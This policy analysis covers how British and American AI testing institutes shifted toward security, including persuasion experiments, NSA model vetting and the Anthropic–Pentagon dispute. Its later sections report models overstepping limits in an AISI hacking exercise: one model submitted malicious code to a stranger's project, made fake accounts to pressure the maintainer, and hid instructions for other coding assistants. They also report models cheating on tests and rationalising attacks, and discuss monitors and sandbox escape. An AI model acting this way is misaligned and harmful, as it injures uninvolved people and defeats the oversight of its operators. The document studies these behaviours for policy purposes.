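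The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the resilience team's first priorities as critical overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. Only fraud and crime requires a culprit, but the descriptions lean toward security. Critical overreliance refers to people who run energy grids and telecommunications networks relying too heavily on AI, and emotional dependence matters partly because it makes users "susceptible to manipulation". By June 2026 the institute had a Societal Impacts team, which studied criminal activity, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or secrets), according to the institute's *Research Engineer* advertisement. Half of these topics involve criminals or other attackers, a larger share than in the 2023 list.

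The work on emotional dependence is substantial. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The researchers also monitored an online forum for users of Character.AI, a chatbot companion service. When the service failed one day in June, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual rate of about 33 an hour. Many users described anxiety, low mood or poor sleep, which the institute compared to withdrawal.

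The survey is decent evidence of how common the habit is, though it does not show that the habit does harm. The forum study is weaker evidence because users of almost any popular service complain loudly when it breaks, and the people who post about a companion app are presumably its keenest users. The institute has also funded outside work on the question. Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* describes funding for a study of how companies design AI companions, including how they make money from users' attachment. The Center for AI Policy had predicted that the renamed institute would confine itself to harms with a clear perpetrator. It was wrong on this subject, since the study covers ordinary products sold by lawful firms.

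### The persuasion experiments

The institute's largest societal project since the change is on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Five of the eight researchers work at the institute, including Summerfield, who has led its societal research since 2024.

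In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something harmless. The researchers paid the human persuaders well and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Some persuaders came through a knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants, and others were top international competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours preparing. A later experiment used professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

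| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved slightly, possibly by chance, and still trailed by about four points. They wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

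The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the quantity of material. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, compared with 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at noticing which persuaders made things up. This matters beyond election interference, since anyone who asks a chatbot about politics may receive a long and confident answer.

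In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, both compared with a neutral chat.

Among participants surveyed again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys who had agreed to long text conversations with strangers, so the results do not show that AI would outperform humans in door-to-door canvassing or persuade people who would rather be left alone.

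Some of the societal research that the institute published in 2025 must have begun under the old name. For example, its survey of nearly 2,500 voters asked about the week before the 2024 general election, and was paired with experiments in which chatbots informed people about as well as internet searches did. The political persuasion conversations, however, took place between late 2025 and spring 2026, since the follow-up in September 2026 came five to ten months later. The institute was therefore still starting big societal studies well after the name changed in February 2025.

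The institute is also still interested in persuasion that involves no attacker. Hackenburg and colleagues discuss scams, disinformation and misaligned AI that persuades its overseers. But they also worry that lawful corporations and campaigns with the best models could gain influence over everyone else, and that AI companies could skew public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

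### Why bias went and other harms stayed

| Societal harm listed in 2023 | Position after February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | Large experiments continue |
| Psychological effects | Surveys, trials and grants, mainly on emotional dependence |
| Effects on democracy | Research on voters' use of chatbots |
| Privacy harms | No area of their own; they appear in a study of AI that deceives people into revealing personal information |
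| Biased outputs and discrimination | Kyle excluded them |

One explanation is that the institute kept the harms it could describe in security terms and lost the rest. Privacy fits this well, because the institute still covers it mainly where someone is being deceived. Career advice fits too. In 2023 the institute asked whether a chatbot advises richer and poorer teenagers differently. It now plans to ask whether advice on careers, health and relationships helps or harms the user's wellbeing. That is a good question, but a model could satisfy every user and pass the new test while still steering poorer users away from careers such as diplomacy.

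The explanation fails for the labour market, which has no attacker and only a distant link to national security but which the institute still says it wants to monitor. An official could also easily have presented bias as a security issue by arguing that unfair AI decisions in policing or welfare would damage trust in the state. And the institute's staff know how to study differences between groups, since Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether AI's lead held across 49 categories of participant.

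Politics better explains the exclusion of bias in particular, though British party politics explains little of it. The Conservatives put bias into the mandate and Labour took it out, roughly the reverse of what their usual positions on discrimination would suggest. Relations with Washington look more important. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) presents the change as Britain aligning itself with new American priorities, and notes that both countries had just refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. This evidence is mostly timing, and the British government said it refused because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance, among other reasons. The new team shared with the Home Office also presumably took more than a week to plan. Most likely, ministers had already wanted closer ties with the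 security agencies, the mood in Washington made bias easy to drop, and the security label gave them a respectable reason to drop it.

In the United States, party politics explains much more. In March 2025, weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, the US institute's research partners received new instructions that no longer mentioned fairness or responsible AI. The Commerce Department did not turn the institute toward national security until June, so that change cannot have caused the deletion. The natural explanation is that the new administration disliked the previous one's priorities.

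The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is a third case. It opened in 2015 to work on the environment and health as well as defence. Kyle told it in 2025 to focus on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned that September after staff unrest over job cuts and abandoned projects. The department said the Turing was independent, but that ministers could fairly have some say in its future because it relied heavily on public money.

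Party politics again explains little, since no change of government prompted the instruction. Securitization in the strict sense does not fit well either, because Kyle used a funder's ordinary power and did not need to suspend any rules. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, did not object to defence work as such, but suspected the government was using it as "cover for broader institutional failure". The institute was already cutting its long list of projects, so the new priority did not cause all the job losses.

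Even so, displacement was greater at the Turing than at AISI. AISI added security work while keeping most of its societal research, whereas the Turing took on more defence work while it was shrinking. After Innes resigned, the Turing's leaders reportedly told staff that health and environment research might continue with money from outside government, but that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. Under the plans in the 2023 paper, the Turing was to help with research into societal impacts. If the staff's account is right, Kyle narrowed AISI's remit and also weakened one of the places that might have taken on the excluded work.

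## How did US model testing move from a civilian centre to a classified process?

Britain kept its model testers in a civilian institute and rewrote their mandate. The US government did much the same in June 2025. A year later it also moved part of the work, when President Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) final authority to decide which AI models are dangerously good at hacking.

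### A civilian centre with no power to compel

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Its founders wanted standard ways to measure frontier models and a common approach with other countries (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, 2025). It could not force companies to do anything. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements that let NIST examine their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and some frontier developers had not signed one.

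In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned its mandate toward national security. His explanation was unusual for a securitizing move, because he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvão and colleagues saw a turn toward speed, and noted that OpenAI had suggested in March that the institute become companies' single "front door" to the government. Their reading fits 2025 well, since Lutnick promised companies fewer rules and introduced no new secrecy. On a strict reading of securitization theory, the change would count mostly as deregulation.

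### Mythos and the rush for a response

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company withheld it from general release and offered it to selected organizations so they could fix the flaws before attackers learned of them. The Decoder reported around 40 such organizations in April, and Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reported 150 in June.

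In securitization theory's terms, the first speaker was therefore a company. Some observers were sceptical, presumably because warning that a product is too powerful to sell also advertises it. Officials took the warning seriously, and for a few weeks they pursued a civilian and a military response at once. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was meanwhile drafting a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them.

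CAISI was poorly placed to compete for the role. Officials had hired a new director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Giving spy agencies a role also had support outside the administration. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for them to lack early access to models that could be used for hacking, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). But he wanted the Commerce Department to have a role as well.

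Trump was due to sign an order in May that would have given the government 90 days with each new model. He called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left as White House AI adviser in March, was reportedly instrumental in the delay, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Sacks dropped his opposition once the period shrank to 30 days. In these accounts, the dispute was about how long companies would have to wait and hardly touched on whether an intelligence agency should do the testing.

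### What section 3 of the order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to produce a classified benchmark to test models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers to submit models.

| Office | Benchmark and framework | Decision on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, for the Defense Department | Builds | Decides |
| CISA, the cyber defence agency, for Homeland Security | Builds | Consulted |
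| Treasury | Builds | No stated role |
| National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| NIST, for the Commerce Department | Consulted | No stated role |

Those designing the tests must consult NIST, but the NSA's director can decide on coverage without doing so. He may include other Defense Department representatives in that decision. The order does not mention CAISI.

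The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" or also decides which models meet it. On a close reading, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, and developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. But the order names no other official to make that second decision, and Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) treats both decisions as the director's.

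The order gives the NSA, CISA and the Treasury equal roles in building the process, but CISA and the Treasury are weaker in practice. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, the Brennan Center noted, while the Treasury knows how to protect banks but lacks the wider expertise. The NSA's leadership had also been purged, though the agency had escaped steep cuts. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have, since the order relies on existing appropriations.

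The NSA's secret cyber tests were less new than the job of deciding which models are covered. Biden had ordered such tests in 2024 but required agencies to share their results with the civilian institute. Trump's order has no such requirement. Under it, the benchmark's three builders share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would not be covered even if it gave excellent advice on making a pathogen.

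Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". These are outside organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model before the public does so they can strengthen their defences. The developer and the government are to "collaborate" in choosing them.

The last part of section 3 bars anyone from reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It does not affect any powers officials have under other laws, so it is narrower than the explicit prohibition on a licensing system that Defense One described.

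### A framework for participants only

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said that only participating companies would see the final version.

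Trump's order makes the benchmark secret, but the framework is unclassified, so classification does not explain why officials have withheld it. A White House official said only "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There may be good reasons to withhold some parts, such as the security arrangements for borrowed models. It is harder to see why the public should not know how officials choose trusted partners or settle disagreements. One rule did become public. Officials told major developers that the tests would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a large gap, because a developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it.

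### One model's route through the process

Suppose a company called Harrow has trained a model, and its own staff find that it is good at breaking into networks. Harrow plans to show the model to a dozen banks in October and release it to the public in November.

Harrow can decline to ask the government whether the model is covered. The NSA would then have little to test before the release, unless Harrow had already shared the model with CAISI or sold it to the NSA. After the release, the NSA could test it much as any customer could.

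Harrow cannot refuse the label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Harrow cannot see the tests behind the decision, and officials might not even tell it the result. The order provides no appeal and, under its closing section, creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government.

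If the model is covered, Harrow can still refuse to hand it over, or lend it for ten days instead of 30. Even if Harrow agrees to the full 30, the testers might find on the 25th day that the model can take over a common kind of factory controller, and Harrow's engineers might think the finding is exaggerated. Section 3 has no rule for settling such a dispute. The Brennan Center concluded in June that developers could apparently go ahead if time ran out before it was resolved.

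Officials might then object to one of the banks and propose a power company. Since the order only calls for the two sides to collaborate, Harrow can insist on its own list. It can also ignore a request to postpone the November release, because section 3 doesn't give anyone the power to require a licence.

But Harrow cannot opt out of other laws. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of Harrow's model, and the Defense Department can exclude its products from military systems. Harrow could challenge either decision in court, probably after it had taken effect.

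### From voluntary text to reported practice

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and a publicly available version, Fable 5. The classified benchmark did not yet exist at the time. According to the Brennan Center, the department apparently acted after another company reported a loophole in the models' safeguards. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

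In July a press report, reposted by Webull as *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that companies might also need explicit government approval for the partners who receive a model early. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that testing was voluntary. Both statements could be true, since a government can control which partners get early access without formally controlling the public release.

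The strongest claim came from VandeHei, who said in December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He added that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of it and calls it smart and proactive. He does not name any of the models or explain what "rejected" means. An official may have told a company to stop, or testers may have found a fault that the company chose to fix, which is how a voluntary scheme ought to work. He may also be counting the June export restrictions.

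My best reading of the evidence would be too confident if it treated one article as proof of a hidden licensing system.

The article suggests that companies sometimes treat the NSA's view as binding. If so, they face something close to regulation, without a published standard or a way to appeal. But informal requests let officials act within days when a model turns out to be dangerous, which is an advantage over a licensing system.

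### An intelligence chief takes charge

In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that coordinates federal work on AI. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. AP named nobody from the Commerce Department, though its list may be incomplete.

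VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies. Another plausible explanation is that Clayton used to run the US securities regulator and knows how to deal with large companies. The task force's early work fits the second explanation. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force was concentrating on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Trump also told it to consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, which is an unusual assignment for an intelligence chief.

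The federal government has adopted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials had already told it to pause its public reports while they carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

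The centre still belongs to the Commerce Department, and the head of NIST is also its acting director. The evidence that the centre informally reports to a White House office comes from two anonymous former officials, who spoke to the Associated Press for a story carried by ABC News. Critics fear that this arrangement could let officials alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, but the story gives no example of an altered finding. The centre remains relevant, since AI companies took their warnings about encryption to it too.

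### Testing, buying and hacking in one department

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department buys AI models and uses them in intelligence and cyber operations. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA's leaders therefore had to judge which models were dangerous while helping to deploy the most advanced ones quickly.

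Defense One noted that the access to "all the models" Kosiba wanted could mean testing a model, using it through the company's own service or running it on government computers. The NSA also hoped to speed up its purchases (Bennet, *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access*, 2026). Even the head of its cybersecurity directorate, David Imbordino, has spoken eagerly of using AI to sort through far more data (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). The agency was already testing Mythos on the defences of US military networks, and testing whether it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

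Hacking experience helps the NSA's testers, and the agency advertises its "hacker mindset" as a strength in defence. But hacking and defence can also conflict. If the testers discovered that Harrow's model could break into a router used by both a foreign army and American hospitals, the agency's hackers would want to keep the flaw secret and use it, while the hospitals would need the manufacturer to fix it. Trump's order provides for a clearinghouse, which the NSA helps to run, to find and repair such flaws, but the order does not settle whether repairing a flaw takes priority over exploiting it.

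The resulting bias could lead an agency to approve a model quickly if it wants the model for its own analysts, or to delay its release if it wants sole use of the model as a hacking tool. One safeguard would be a rule barring the NSA from using models lent for testing for any other purpose. The order allows for "use" requirements on borrowed models, so the framework may contain such a rule, but outsiders cannot check.

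### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a disagreement over procurement can become a finding about national security. Most of the facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

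On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a danger to national security. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. By April the NSA was nevertheless using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

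Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the one made under the narrower law. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, in the name of security, for criticizing them in public. The officials' whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, which rested mostly on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

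In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to the fullest account of the opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the broader law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no switch to turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views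 on regulation.

The Pentagon's worry is reasonable up to a point, since an army should not depend on software that might refuse an order. But all AI developers shape their models through training, so the majority's reading of the law could apply to almost any of them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required deceptive or subversive intent. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

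Neither court was ruling on model tests, and no public evidence shows that officials have threatened to designate a company for refusing one. Still, a developer considering refusal now knows what the NSA's parent department can do to a supplier that displeases it. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and four other companies have signed agreements to deploy their technology on military networks. Several of the developers whose models the NSA wants to test could therefore lose military business.

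The government needs the companies too, which limits how hard it can push them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May 2026 officials described a new AI contract that left out the "any lawful use" clause and barred using the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to serve as a template for other companies. The limit on Americans' data resembles one of the two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop in February.

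## Does a security mandate crowd out work on misalignment?

Critics of the security turn plausibly argue that an agency built to find adversaries will look for a hostile user, so it will measure what a model can do for an attacker and neglect what the model does when nobody asks it to misbehave. In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy feared such neglect and imagined models malfunctioning in water systems, power grids or financial markets. Models had by then already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down. As far as outsiders can tell, the classified US tests fit the critics' prediction. The British case mostly contradicts it, because AISI's work on misalignment grew after its name changed.

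### What a hacking test misses

To test for misuse, the tester plays the attacker, switches off the safeguards and asks for the most harmful thing the model can do. Testing for misalignment is harder because the tester cannot ask for the bad behaviour, and has to set up a situation where the model could misbehave and see whether it does. According to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, these methods are still at an early stage and can fail if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves well as a result.

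Models with similar abilities can behave very differently. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested several models in simulated hacking exercises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an uninvolved person's software in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1. The newer model would presumably score at least as high on a benchmark of hacking ability, so an agency that relied on such a benchmark would miss this difference in behaviour.

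A hacking score still gives some idea of how much damage a misaligned model could do, because a model that cannot hack cannot break into anybody's network, however badly it behaves.

### The American tests

The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. A model that attacks strangers unprompted can therefore get the same score as one that attacks only on request. President Biden's 2024 memorandum was broader, since it assigned the civilian institute to test models that act autonomously.

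The order did not end the other work of CAISI, the civilian centre, but it is hard to tell from outside how much of that work concerns misalignment. In July 2026 CAISI and the AI Security Institute (AISI) released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI lists it as a test of cyber capabilities, but a single report is weak evidence of CAISI's priorities. Officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, so any silence about misalignment could reflect secrecy rather than neglect. It is also a problem that people outside government cannot tell which.

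People in Washington's security circles did take an interest in misalignment. Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the national security think tank CNAS published *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), which stressed that no human had directed the intrusion and that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Trump had signed his order seven weeks before the disclosure, so its drafters could not have taken the attack into account. Officials finished the voluntary framework about two weeks after the disclosure and may have added something about unprompted behaviour, but they have not made the text public.

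The American evidence therefore shows a narrow benchmark. It does not show that anyone stopped working on misalignment to build it.

### What Britain funded and published

Less than a month after the institute changed its name, AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warned both that criminals or other adversaries could misuse AI and that developers could lose control of highly intelligent systems. When the institute published its research agenda that May, UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reported an increasing emphasis on alignment and control. The institute defines alignment research as the study of how reliably AI systems behave as intended. Control research examines how people can oversee a system even if it is somewhat misaligned.

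In February 2026 AISI announced grants to 60 projects through the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with outside partners. The fund's total had reached £27 million. For comparison, AISI's annual budget is £66 million. The £27 million isn't a simple share of that budget, because partners provide some of it and the grants may be spread over more than one year.

AISI's blog gives a rough measure of its priorities. The table classifies each post by risk, based on its title and one-line summary. Posts that cover several risks, including most general model tests, count as "other".

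| Main subject | Year before 14 February 2025 | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment or loss of control | 1 | 7 |
| Misuse or attacks on AI models | 2 | 6 |
| Other | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 23 | 33 |

The one post from the earlier year set out a plan for "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe), with a focus on loss of control. The seven later posts include a benchmark that tests whether models can copy themselves without human help, a contest between methods for catching models that deliberately do badly on tests, and alignment tests of three Claude models.

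This count is crude because a post may announce a year's research or a small software tool, and someone else could reasonably move two or three posts between rows. Research papers would be a better measure than blog posts. Still, the counts for misalignment and misuse both grew, whereas critics had predicted that misalignment would lose ground to misuse.

The rise does not prove that the security mandate was good for misalignment research. AISI might have done even more of it with the same money under its old name. AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now lists more than 100 technical staff, so it could expand almost everything. The models also became more capable. In early 2024 few could work alone for long enough to do anything very surprising, but AISI found that the length of cyber tasks they could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. AI developers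 and independent evaluators also took up the same questions, which gave AISI's staff more methods to borrow and more people to debate with.

Evidence from inside the institute would be more convincing, such as a good proposal on misalignment that managers rejected because it involved no adversary. None of the critics quoted so far has cited such a case.

The work may also have narrowed in a subtler way. Four of the seven posts concern control, the branch of the subject that comes most naturally to security professionals, since it involves treating the model as a suspect and working out how to catch it. Research into why models go wrong and how to improve their training is a less natural fit for a security agency. The Alignment Project goes a fair way towards addressing this concern, but it mostly pays outsiders to do the work.

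### A misuse test goes wrong

The day after CNAS published its warning, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems. Models in a routine hacking exercise had started acting against real people and organizations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, and then found such actions in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs came from Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

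In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that the real target relies on. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's project on the public internet and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The institute says nobody suffered real-world harm.

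The test's design partly supports the critics. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given the models internet access to mirror "the tools an attacker would have". That makes sense if the danger is a person misusing the model, but much less sense if the model may pick its own targets. AISI's staff had some warning of this problem before the institute's tests took it into account. A week earlier they had reported cheating by models in all of the institute's cyber capability tests, and in March they had published a benchmark of whether models can break out of sandboxes, the sealed environments in which testers run them.

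On the other hand, security staff caught the incident by watching network traffic. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access and monitoring with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) quotes the institute as saying the incident showed "a shift in the risk landscape", because harm can arise without deliberate misuse.

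### Did the model think its victim was real?

During the exercise, Mythos 5 called the people it attacked "personas", as if they were characters in the test. If it had good reason to think so, the attack was closer to an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues, all at AISI, investigated whether it did.

When a model's working memory fills up during a long task, it writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. From each edited summary, they let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the internet, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real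 person. They ran 225 continuations for each of ten models.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Most other models in the main comparison showed the same gap between answers and actions, though less often.

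The researchers also catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was fake. In the most common one, a model inferred that the project's owner must be a bot because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model continue its task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards it, because a model that finds reasons to disregard an obstacle finishes more tasks.

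The gap between answers and actions is strong evidence, because the clarifications removed the most innocent explanation. The account of what caused the gap is much weaker because, as the researchers acknowledge, AISI lacks detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

They also built 100 new simulated exercises to test whether the incident was a fluke, and ran them on six models besides the two Mythos models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs. Of the other five, three did so in 1% to 8% of runs and two never did. One of those two, GPT-5.5, held back mostly because it expected practical difficulties, such as failing to create an account, rather than because it thought the attack was wrong.

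These rates may not predict how the models would behave outside the tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Newer Anthropic models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that somebody was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether the drop in attacks reflects better values or better guesses about the test.

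A body with "security" in its name did this work and published it, including methods, numbers and the names of commercial products, which matters for the dispute over priorities. The work was not only a reaction to the summer's incidents, because *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had already described methods for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Four of the six October investigators had worked on that April report, so the institute had experienced people to investigate when its own test went wrong.

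The work does lean toward hacking, though. All the October experiments took place within cybersecurity exercises, and the researchers offer no evidence about how the same models behave elsewhere. In September, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had used the same kind of scenario in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, and found that the model sometimes kept attacking even when its instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. A misaligned model might do just as much damage while assisting an accountant, and these tests would not reveal it.

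### How ministers explained the incidents

On 7 September Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, acknowledged to Parliament that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated through channels nobody had meant them to have. But Narayan argued in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the incidents occurred because the models ran without strong enough controls, and that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them.

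His remedies followed from that diagnosis. He cited £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build a government team for incidents involving AI agents. He also pointed to guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre and a bill to strengthen the cyber defences of essential services. He announced no new money for alignment and mentioned it once, when describing AISI's job.

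Narayan was probably right about those incidents. A model in a properly sealed test environment cannot attack anyone outside it, whatever its goals. His answer works less well for models in everyday use, which need access to email, code and payments to be useful. Monitoring also has limits. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would likely have missed one of the company's other incidents because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

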